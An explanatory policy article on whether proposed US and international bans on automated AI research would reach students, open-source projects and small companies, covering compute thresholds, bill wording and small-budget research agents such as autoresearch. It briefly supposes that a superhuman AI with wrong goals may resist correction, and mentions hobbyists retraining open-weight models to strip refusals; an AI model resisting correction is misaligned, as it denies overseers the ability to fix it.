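# Can a Ban on Automated AI Research Reach Open-Source Developers and Academics?

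## What would be banned, and who the small actors are

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to propose, code, run or interpret experiments meant to improve AI systems, with little human work on each experiment. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has since examined that request. By late September, Representative Ro Khanna of California was planning a bill to ban, until federal safeguards exist, models that recursively improve themselves (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed legal speed limits to prevent the full version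 of that loop in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

A ban on automated AI research is a precursor-activity ban. It forbids an activity that leads to a feared outcome, here superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in every domain), rather than only the outcome itself. The proposals are mostly aimed at large developers, the companies that train the most capable models on clusters of many thousands of AI chips. Khanna's bill would create an agency to focus on the models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. But some of the research can be done on a single server, with software that is free to download. Small actors (academic groups, open-source projects, small companies and individuals without a large cluster) can therefore do it too, and it is far from obvious that a ban could reach them.

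### How an AI experiment works

An experiment usually starts with an idea for a change that might help, such as a different order for the training data or a new rule for how quickly the model's parameters change during learning. The parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine a model's output. Someone writes the change into the training program and starts a training run, in which chips feed text through the model and adjust the parameters so that its predictions get slightly better with each batch. The researcher then scores the new model on text that was not in its training data, compares it with an otherwise identical model that lacks the change, and keeps or drops the idea. Most ideas get dropped, so people try them first on small models, which can train in minutes, while the largest take months.

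The training run itself has never needed much human attention, and people spend their hours on the work around it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides that work by who does it. Research engineers write the code, watch the run for crashes, fix bugs and collect data. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve the computing time. The report also ranks the work by how hard it is for AI, from engineering through conducting experiments and having ideas to setting the direction of a whole programme. At the time of the workshop, most of AI's value came from engineering. AI has since become more capable at the harder work, though how much more is disputed. IFP finds signs of fast improvement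 in "research taste", the ability to pick experiments worth running, but calls the evidence for it less clear than the evidence on coding.

A research agent is a language model plus software that lets it plan, write code, run experiments and read the results in a loop. A much-discussed example is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put online in early 2026. It needs one chip, one file of training code and one score. The agent edits the file, trains a small model for about five minutes, reads the score and repeats, running about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred a night. Fortune (2026) quotes Karpathy as claiming that a swarm of agents can work on any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate". An agent can work on prediction error all night because the score comes back quickly and its meaning is not disputed, but much of a scientist's work has no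 such score.

### Three levels of automation

A researcher using a coding assistant asks for a piece of code, reads it and decides what to do with it. With an overnight agent, the researcher picks the goal and the metric, and the agent chooses and runs the experiments. In a full recursive self-improvement loop, the system builds its own successor, which takes over the research.

Companies have begun to measure how much of their AI research is automated. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, which is roughly how the overnight agent works. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August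 2026, up from under 1% in February, and none at AL5.

The Epoch scale measures how little the human does, not whether a system improves itself recursively. An unsupervised agent could spend years tuning small models without producing a better version of itself. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports on a scale that does measure recursion, from a Chinese preprint of September 2026. Its five levels run from largely human-led development to systems that improve the way they improve themselves. An activity can rank high on one scale and low on the other, so a legislator who wants to stop "self-improving AI" has to decide which scale the law should use.

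Even then the line is hard to draw. The same model on the same chips can work as an assistant or as an overnight agent, depending on how often a person checks on it. If the law requires human approval of each experiment, a researcher can approve a hundred at once. Toner and colleagues gave up on separating AI that helps researchers from AI that replaces them, arguing that real workflows mix the two, and they count any use of AI that speeds up AI research as automation. That definition is sensible in a workshop report, but in a statute it would cover nearly everyone in the field, since researchers now routinely use language models to filter training data and grade other models' answers.

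Drafters could instead define the banned research by its purpose. Anthropic did this in November, when it promised not to use each new frontier model, for 14 days after training, for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the pledge and finds it absurdly small. Its wording would also cause a problem in a general law. A company can sort its projects by aim because it assigns them, but a doctoral project on why some training method works aims to understand the method and, quite often, to improve it.

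There is also no agreed way to measure how automated a piece of research is. Anthropic based its 26% figure on internal work records, including Slack messages, which a lone researcher does not have. METR, an outside evaluator, had unusually deep access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the confidential evidence could still plausibly be interpreted in several ways. IFP favours thresholds but leaves open whether they should be based on the speed of the research, the kind of capability it develops, or something else.

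### Why ban the activity

People who want to ban automated AI research argue that banning only the strongly superhuman systems it might produce would come too late, because such a system may resist correction if it has the wrong goals, and its makers can no longer count on going back to an earlier model. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, adds reasons to think the research stage is dangerous too. Ten thousand agents each writing a thousand tokens (word fragments) a second would produce about 10^12 tokens a day, while a thousand people reading full-time get through about 10^8 words. Better AI would also speed up the next round of research. And automation would favour work on capabilities, which has clear scores, over work on safety, which mostly lacks them. The main doubt is whether this feedback loop would ever lead to runaway progress. Experiments take time, data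 and chips are finite, and good ideas may get harder to find. Lermen assumes, in a simple model of exponential growth, that automated research overcomes all of these limits. Toner and colleagues found no consensus among experts and warned that new data might not settle the matter, because each camp can explain away the other's evidence. The measurements so far conflict. IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarking shows a new, higher trend in capabilities with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. If the doubters are right, a ban would forbid a lot of useful research to prevent something that was not going to happen.

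### Open weights, FLOP and H100-equivalents

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can read those requests, refuse them or close the account. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without an internet connection and train it further, including to stop it from refusing requests, and the publisher cannot recall it.

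A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP measures how much computing a training run or experiment used. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six FLOP per parameter for each token of training text. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert their capacity to a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that can do about 10^15 operations a second in the number format usually used for training. A chip twice as fast counts as two. The unit is rough because it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips. Training runs also reach perhaps 40% of the rated speed. At that rate, eight H100s deliver about 3 × 10^15 operations a second and can train the billion-parameter model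 above in about ten hours.

The same eight chips would need about a century to reach 10^25 FLOP. A House bill from Representative Greg Casar counts systems as advanced starting at that level, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

### Four kinds of small actor

Small actors have little in common except that they lack a big computing cluster. The table gives typical cases, but there are many exceptions. Some university groups get time on national supercomputers, and some hobbyists can afford a lot of compute.

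| | Hardware | Funding | Visibility | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic group | One or a few shared servers, plus time on a university cluster | Grants, fellowships, donated cloud credit | High: papers, grant reports, university purchasing | Publications, degrees, curiosity |
| Open-source project | Contributors' own machines, sponsored cloud time | Donations or a sponsor company, often nothing | Code in the open, contributors sometimes pseudonymous and in many countries | Shared tools, reputation, a belief in openness |
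| Small company | Rented chips, from a handful to a few hundred | Investors, customers | Registered and taxed, but secretive about methods | A product, or a sale to a larger company |
| Individual | A gaming card or two, or a rented server by the hour | Own money | Close to none until they publish | Curiosity, reputation, sometimes money or ideology |

The visibility column is the difficult one for a regulator, because actors with more hardware are not always easier to see. A small company may have fifty times the computing power of a university group and publish nothing, while the group describes its methods in detail. Motive also matters, because an academic who cannot publish a forbidden result or put it in a grant application has lost most of the reason to produce it, whereas a start-up can still sell a better product without explaining how it was made. People also move between the rows.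 A doctoral student, for example, may maintain an open-source project at weekends and found a company on it after graduating.

### A student with one server

Suppose a graduate student has access to one server with eight H100s. She downloads an open-weight model and a public research agent, then uses two of the chips to run the agent's model and the other six to run experiments. Each evening she writes a page of instructions and names the score she wants to improve. If each experiment takes one chip five minutes, the six chips can run nearly six hundred in an eight-hour night. In the morning she reads the log, keeps what looks promising and writes new instructions. Her project is automated AI research by any reasonable definition, but it is not yet recursive self-improvement, because the small models she trains never replace the model that does the research.

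She could change that without buying anything by telling the agent to fine-tune a copy of its own model (train it a little further on chosen examples) and running whichever copy scored best each night. The system would then be improving itself, at least in the literal sense. Live Science describes a similar system that adjusted the training of a 30-billion-parameter model over four rounds, for modest gains. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told the magazine that real recursion would also require a system to enhance its own hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world, neither of which she can provide. A ban on "models that improve themselves" might still cover her fine-tuning but miss the six hundred nightly experiments, which are more likely to produce something useful.

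Whether a ban reaches her depends on four tests. The first is coverage, or whether the rule's definitions, thresholds and exemptions apply to what she does. A threshold based on computing power may exclude her entirely, while a rule that names the activity may cover most of her department. The second is detection, or whether anyone could find out what she does. She may well publish her work, which would make detection easy, but an inspector with only the server's electricity bill would struggle to tell her agent from a colleague's climate model.

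The test of deterrence or cut-off is whether a penalty would make a small actor stop, or whether the state could deny them the inputs through an upstream control, meaning a limit on a supplier of models, software, cloud computing or chips. Upstream controls work better on future models than on those the actor has already downloaded.

The last factor is consequence, or how much it matters if the ban misses her. Lermen's arithmetic about unreadable output is based on ten thousand agents, and she runs a handful. She can't train a frontier model from scratch. But she might find a better training method using small models and post it online, where a company with ten thousand chips can read it the same day.

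## What the proposed bans and existing laws say about small actors

The most detailed proposed ban is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose staff argue for an international halt to progress toward superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out the treaty, which the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. It would limit both computing and research. The limits on computing would barely affect a student with one server, but the limits on research could end her project.

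### Computing limits in the MIRI agreement

The agreement would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement adds a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant or agent. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to move it into a monitored facility.

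The student's eight H100s deliver about 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP a second at 40% of their rated speed. Dividing each limit by that rate gives the time she would need to reach it using the whole server for a single run. The table compares her with a lab that owns 16 chips, the most the agreement allows outside a monitored facility, and with a small company that has 200.

| Limit | 8 H100s | 16 H100s | 200 H100s |
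|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP: approval and monitoring | 36 days | 18 days | a day and a half |
| 10^23 FLOP: ban on post-training | 1 year | 6 months | 2 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP: ban on all training | 10 years | 5 years | 5 months |

Her actual work is far below these limits. A five-minute experiment on one chip uses about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP and would have to be some 80,000 times larger to need approval. Nearly six hundred experiments a night use about 7 × 10^19 FLOP, so her total would pass 10^22 FLOP after five months of nights, but the limits apply to each training run, not to the total. This leaves a gap in the computing rules, because thousands of tiny runs can produce a better training method without producing a large model.

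Her fine-tuning would probably be legal too. The separate limit for post-training suggests that inspectors would count only the computing used for fine-tuning, not for training the original model. If they counted both, she could not lawfully fine-tune a model such as gpt-oss-120B, because OpenAI used roughly 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train it.

The chip limit also leaves out most academic groups that own their hardware. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to the one at a well-funded university lab. MIRI says it chose the computing limits to exclude most household and personal use. But even eight rented chips usually sit in a commercial data centre with thousands of others. The data centre would be a monitored facility, so inspectors could check what all its chips were doing, including those eight. A hobbyist with a gaming card at home would therefore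 face less monitoring than one who rents a faster machine by the hour.

Academics with time on a national supercomputer would have to report their code, data and estimated computing for any run above 10^22 FLOP, then get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Scher and colleagues also want inspectors to check that these medium-sized runs use only approved methods, perhaps from a whitelist, because a novel method would be evidence of forbidden research. A group that wanted to test a new training method at this scale would therefore be asking inspectors to approve the kind of work they were there to detect.

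All of these limits could change, so a server that is legal when the student buys it might be illegal by the time she graduates. The agreement's technical body could revise the definitions as the field develops, unless one of the two leading governments vetoed the change. In an emergency, its director-general could alter the main thresholds for up to thirty days before needing the governments' approval.

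The training limits also don't cover the two chips that run her agent, because those chips only do inference, which means running a finished model. Scher and colleagues set no FLOP limit on inference because they want people to keep using existing AI. They say that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments must control inference as well as training, and that this would take more invasive measures. The agreement was meant to stop progress before anyone built such a model. If open-weight models can already do a useful share of the research, then by Scher and colleagues' reasoning the computing limits came too late, at least for models that people have already downloaded.

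### Limits on the research itself

Scher and colleagues do not expect limits on computing to work for long without limits on research. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year, so the smallest cluster that governments need to watch shrinks at the same rate. Eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor them all and think it would be wrong to try. They therefore propose restricting research into better methods, though they admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

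This reasoning leaves little room to exempt small actors. The drafters turned to research limits because they feared that small computers would one day be enough to train a powerful model. They want to prevent exactly the kind of discovery a university group might make, such as how to train one on eight chips.

Article VIII contains the agreement's research limits. As MIRI summarises them, they cover decentralised training, the design and manufacture of better AI chips, and training methods that would "significantly increase" the capabilities of general-purpose AI toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing needed to get there. The article explicitly permits work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation. The student could still do some training research, because a new learning-rate schedule that lowers a small model's prediction error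 by half a percent is neither a significant increase nor a dramatic reduction. A few hundred such improvements together might be.

A stricter related draft, *Article VIII*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft restricts research that meets any one of five conditions.

The broadest condition covers improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that would make the models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It has no qualifier like "significantly", so a small improvement would count. The student tests her ideas on small models, but researchers use small models largely because some of what works on them also works on big ones. So whether her project is restricted could depend on whether her result carries over to frontier models. She cannot know that before she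 runs the experiment, and she may not be able to test it afterwards.

Another condition covers distributed or decentralised training, in which computers in different places train one model together, and training methods optimised for consumer hardware or other widely available machines. Of all the conditions, this one affects small actors most directly. A company with ten thousand data-centre chips has little reason to make training work well on gaming cards, but this may be the main technical problem for an open-source project that pools its contributors' computers. The drafters have reason to include the condition, because people who can train good models on scattered home computers do not need the large clusters that inspectors can watch.

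The draft also restricts research into approaches to AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues worry that such an approach might need so little computing that the FLOP limits would be useless against it. This condition could cover a theorist who doesn't use a server at all. The remaining two conditions cover advances in making AI chips and designing better ones. Most small actors can't do this work, though some university engineering departments do both.

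An international agency would then sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would have to monitor "controlled" research and make it available to the agency for review, and prevent anyone in their territory from doing "banned" research. Researchers could ask the agency which class their work belonged to, or ask it to change the categories. Whether the student could continue her work therefore depends largely on a classification that nobody has made yet. She could continue under supervision if the agency classed small-scale training experiments as controlled, but would have to stop if it classed them as banned. The article has no exemption based on computing power, funding or academic status.

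The prohibition covers more than the people who do banned research. Governments could not assist or encourage the research either, and the draft's examples of assistance include funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing. A state that paid for the student's fellowship would be funding it, a professor at a public university who advised her would be supervising it, and a public repository with her code on it would be hosting it. Academic research depends on all of these kinds of support, so a similar law could stop an academic project without anyone inspecting the server, but an individual who pays for her own hardware and keeps her results to herself doesn't need any of them.

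Both versions of Article VIII apply regardless of how automated the research is. A doctoral student who spent three years finding a better training method by hand would fall under the same restriction as an agent that found it overnight. This avoids having to decide how much human approval makes an experiment "human", but it makes the ban much wider, covering a good part of ordinary machine-learning research as well as automated research. Scher and colleagues accept that the restriction may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". They expect it to affect a limited number of people, because they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute. That number could grow if research agents let people with less training do useful work.

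A treaty binds governments, so each country would also need a law that applied to the student. The drafters' main American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its "born secret" doctrine, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone comes up with it, even a private citizen who has never seen a classified document. The courts have not settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case as moot before the Supreme Court could rule. A law against publishing training methods would raise the same free-speech question for a field that puts most of its academic work online.

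### The Sanders–Casar bill

The leading American proposal also combines a computing threshold with a rule about what AI can do. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and introduced it on 23 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems.

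The sponsors' public definition of superintelligence narrowed between an early summary and the bill's introduction. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, included systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By the introduction, a system had to exceed human performance across most domains, according to the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also include any AI capable of disempowering humanity. The early wording would have been a particular problem for publishers of open-weight models, since they cannot control how other people modify their models.

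The pause would not affect the student. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that it would apply only to training that uses more than 10^25 operations, far more than the student's server could perform.

However, the bill also has a rule against "precursors", which puts her in a much worse position. Del Schlangen reported in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026 that the bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. As Schlangen describes it, this rule depends on what a system can do, not on the amount of computing behind it.

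An open-weight model combined with a research agent, running six hundred experiments a night, arguably has the capacity to automate AI research. If so, the student would possess a forbidden system from the moment she installed it, and internal use would count as deployment even if she never released anything. Her university might count as funding the system, and the volunteers who wrote the agent might count as having developed it. Her lawyer could reply that the bill defines a precursor as something that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that tuning small models on one server could not. A court might not accept this, because the bill names the capacity to automate AI research as a precursor in its own right.

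Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the existing penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Organisations could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as legal action to dissolve a company, cancel its charter and permanently end its business. An informal open-source project has no charter to cancel, so any penalties would fall on its contributors as individuals. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations. In criminal law, recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so a contributor who had read about the ban and hoped it did not apply to a hobby project could still be liable.

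The sponsors talk mainly about large companies. Sanders says he does not want the future of humanity left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". But both the early summary and the release on the bill's introduction say that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence, and neither mentions an exemption for academic research or open-source software. Prosecutors might leave students alone, but a university's lawyers would have to base their advice on the text, and many would probably tell a department not to take the risk.

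Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. He quotes the sponsors' statement in their release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". He also cites METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that the company's use of AI in research accounted for most of the acceleration. One could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, he writes, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier. The objection is strong because the sponsors supplied the evidence for it. If their description is accurate, the ban would apply to existing systems from the day it took effect.

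The bill's supporters describe a narrower target. Casar said on a press call that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Representative Ro Khanna went further on NBC's *Meet the Press* on 27 September, saying that AI that trains itself is "something we don't have the capability to do right now", according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. If the ban covered only that, today's assistants and most overnight agents would be legal. But Khanna was talking about recursive self-improvement, and the precursor in the bill is the capacity to automate AI research, so his remark does not answer Schlangen, who wrote almost two months later. Schlangen notes that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

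The difference may soon matter. Both versions of the bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, were in committee when Landes wrote, after Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. That month Casar posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement, and proposed a "skinny bill" only on that subject for the new Congress. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he referred to the broader act. If the drafters of a skinny bill copied the act's list of precursors, the student would be no better off. A definition that required a system to build its own successor would exclude her nightly experiments but might still cover her fine-tuning loop.

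### Khanna's plan and milder proposals

Khanna had announced his own bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, but had not introduced it when Stan reported on it on 29 September. Its temporary ban would cover AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. The student writes her agent new instructions every morning and chooses the score it tries to improve, so she could reasonably claim to provide human input. Someone who left the fine-tuning loop running for a month would have a weaker claim.

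The plan's enforcement provisions fit large companies better than small projects. Khanna wants independent auditors inside every frontier lab, reporting directly to the planned federal agency, and nobody could put an auditor in every university computer room. But Common Dreams reports that he also wants to make it a crime for developers to turn off an AI system's safeguards, including its kill switch or logs, or to deploy a system they know is unauthorised. Hobbyists routinely retrain open-weight models to stop them refusing requests. If the final text counted refusals as safeguards and hobbyists as developers, it could criminalise many people who are not trying to improve AI research.

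*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Britain has its own bill against superintelligent AI. Amodei's proposed speed limit, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, is much milder than any of these bans.

An older Senate bill, S. 2938, shows how a law could regulate open-weight models without regulating most of the people who use them. Introduced in 2025, it would apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. Its definition of "deploy" includes releasing an advanced system as open source, according to the text on Congress.wiki. A company could not avoid the law by giving its model away, but a student who downloaded the model would not become a covered developer just by running it. The law might still affect her if the company decided not to release its next model.

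### Laws already in force

Existing AI laws restrict small actors less than the proposed bans would. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and it puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but the law does not forbid any kind of research. Even if the student used the whole server for one training run, it would take about a thousand years to reach the law's compute threshold.

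The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development, so an academic experiment can fall outside the law however much computing it uses. The Act also frees publishers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A research exemption is easy to justify in a product-safety law, because a laboratory experiment has no customers to harm. In a ban on automated AI research, the same exemption would cover much of the research the ban is meant to stop, including a good deal of the work at large companies.

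The table shows who each rule covers as written. It does not show whether anyone would enforce the rule against a small project.

| Instrument | Trigger | Small actors | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement, computing limits | Training above 10^22 FLOP, or more than 16 H100-equivalents | Mostly outside if they own their chips; many small companies covered | Left to national law; sanctions or, as a last resort, force against those who try to build superintelligence | Proposal |
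| Article VIII, both drafts | The subject of the research | Covered, with no exemption for size | Left to national law | Proposal |
| Sanders–Casar bill, pause | More than 10^25 operations | Outside | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of companies | In committee, November 2026 |
| Sanders–Casar bill, precursor rule | Any of six traits, including the capacity to automate AI research | Arguably covered, even for possession | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of companies | In committee, November 2026 |
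| Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act | AI that improves itself and modifies its objectives without human input | Unclear | Criminal penalties for disabling safeguards or knowingly deploying an unauthorised system | Announced, September 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Outside | Civil fines | In force |
| EU AI Act | Type of system or model, with extra duties for systemic risk | Pure research excluded; lighter duties for open source | Fines | In force, with some duties still to come |

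## Experiments with public research agents on small budgets

The Sanders–Casar bill could make the student's setup illegal if the setup has the capacity to automate AI research. It can probably automate one kind of research, tuning a training program to improve a score. Public research agents can do this overnight on a single chip, and they sometimes find improvements that experienced people have missed. They do much worse on open-ended questions. When researchers gave two agents one such question each, along with six days and thousands of dollars, expert graders rejected both of the resulting papers.

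### One cycle of autoresearch

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) divides the work between three files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and neither the agent nor the researcher is supposed to change it. The agent edits the second, the training file, which contains the model's design and the rule for adjusting its parameters. The researcher writes the third, a page of instructions in plain English. The score is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions, so lower is better.

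*AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that worked on Karpathy's task with one H100. Each agent used Claude Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic. The original program scored 0.99476, and the first successful cycle went like this:

1. An agent proposed halving the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters.
2. It changed one number in the training file, from 2^19 tokens to 2^18.
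3. It trained a new model for the usual five minutes. The smaller batches left time for about twice as many adjustments.
4. The new model scored 0.98573, so the agent kept the change, and later experiments started from the edited file. If the score had been worse, the agent would have thrown the change away.

The agents ran 75 experiments and kept seven changes, which together lowered the score by 1.7%. Each experiment took five minutes of training, for a total of just over six hours of chip time. That would cost less than $20 at a rental price of $3 an hour, not including the charge for using Claude.

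More than half of the improvement came from halving the batch size, a gain that may not carry over to serious training. A five-minute run has time for few adjustments to the model, so doubling their number helps a lot, but a run that lasts for weeks already has plenty. Karpathy fixed the time so that the agent could compare models of different sizes fairly. As a result, the agent searches for the best model that one particular chip can train in five minutes, and Karpathy warns that results from different machines are not comparable.

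Some of the other changes the agents kept improved the score by only about 0.0005, or one part in two thousand. Gains this small can be luck, because two runs of the same program with different random starting points give slightly different scores. If an agent tries a hundred useless changes, the luckiest will typically beat the average by about 2.5 standard deviations of that random variation, and a simple loop will keep it. The *AutoScientists* team reran the original program to measure the variation. Repeating every promising experiment would be a better safeguard but would use more chip time.

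Small actors can get the software easily, because its licence allows anyone to copy and modify it. Karpathy tested it on an H100, but he refers people with MacBooks and other small computers to modified versions. He suggests they train on a collection of simple short stories, since even a tiny model can learn something from those.

### What the loop has found

Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that Karpathy's own agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found some 20 improvements. The student's six chips could run as many experiments in a long night.

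Karpathy then applied all the changes to a larger model, with 24 layers instead of 12, and they still worked. Schmid reports in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* that the time needed to match GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours on a server with eight H100s. The agent had noticed, for example, that one component lacked a scaling factor, which left the model's attention spread too thinly over the text. Karpathy had missed this even though he had already tuned the code carefully. A later round of autoresearch cut the time to 1.65 hours, according to the software company Apidog.

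An 11% saving is useful, but shortly before the run, Karpathy and another contributor had found a bigger one by switching the project to a different training dataset, which cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. The published version of autoresearch could not have found this, because the agent is not allowed to change the data. Schmid also points out that the run was not a controlled study. Nobody gave a skilled person the same two days and the same chips for comparison. The larger model was still tiny by current standards, so the test is weak evidence about whether the changes would help a frontier model.

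Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a set of methods that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years to automate the search for good model designs and settings. AutoML systems mostly try random or evolutionary variations, while Karpathy's agent can read papers, form a hypothesis and write whatever code it needs to test it. He called one older method "totally useless by comparison". He is probably right that the agent can search more widely, but a ban on software that runs training experiments and keeps the best result would also cover AutoML.

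People have used the loop for other purposes too. Tobias Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, reported a 19% improvement in a model trained on internal company data after 37 experiments overnight. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, describes someone who gave Claude a 2023 research paper from Apple and had it do 90 experiments on how to run a model too large for a computer's memory. The stricter draft of Article VIII might restrict this kind of work, because it can make AI cheaper to use.

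It is less clear that the loop can produce new ideas. Some evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half, in 77 steps. The contest's official history lists AI agents as contributors to four of those steps, each alongside a person. The agents made fairly shallow changes, such as a more efficient way of reading memory, though many recent human contributions were no deeper. One agent also found that the compiled program was ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. Since the agents' builders did not disclose their failed attempts or how much computing they used, outsiders cannot tell how efficient the agents were.

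Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a larger automated search on the same contest and reported that its agents beat its human baseline. It used about 5% of its runs for pruning, removing the agents' changes one at a time to see which were needed. In one series, pruning improved the record by about 20 training steps, because some changes that had seemed to help were harmful.

The NanoGPT-Bench benchmark gives a much lower estimate of what agents can do. According to the link-sharing site backlist, autoresearch and two commercial coding agents recovered only 9.3% of the progress people had made on a months-long task. They mostly tuned hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) cites experiments that suggest the loop gains less from a bigger agent than from combining the agent with a conventional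 optimisation program. If that is right, small actors may not lose much by using a weaker model for this sort of tuning.

### Agents that write papers or modify themselves

Autoresearch needs a person to choose the score. AI Scientist-v2, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, chooses its own hypothesis, runs the experiments and writes a paper. In 2025, three of its papers went to anonymous reviewers at a workshop of ICLR, a large AI conference. One was rated highly enough for acceptance, and the system's creators withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reviews this system and many others.

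Peer review is a weak test, however. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. Agents can also produce papers cheaply, so a developer could submit dozens and announce only the successes. Sakana did disclose that only one of its three papers was accepted, but that is a very small sample, from a workshop.

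Automated reviewers have problems too. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) used one to score 39 papers from each of three commercial agents. Anthropic's Claude Code averaged 5.45, OpenAI's Codex 4.93 and Moonshot's Kimi Code 4.24. Eight of the Claude Code papers passed the threshold for acceptance at ICLR, and none of the Kimi Code papers did. But the same reviewer gave an average of 5.59 to human-written papers that ICLR had accepted and 5.34 to those it had rejected. Because it barely separated these two groups, its scores are weak evidence of the quality of the agents' papers.

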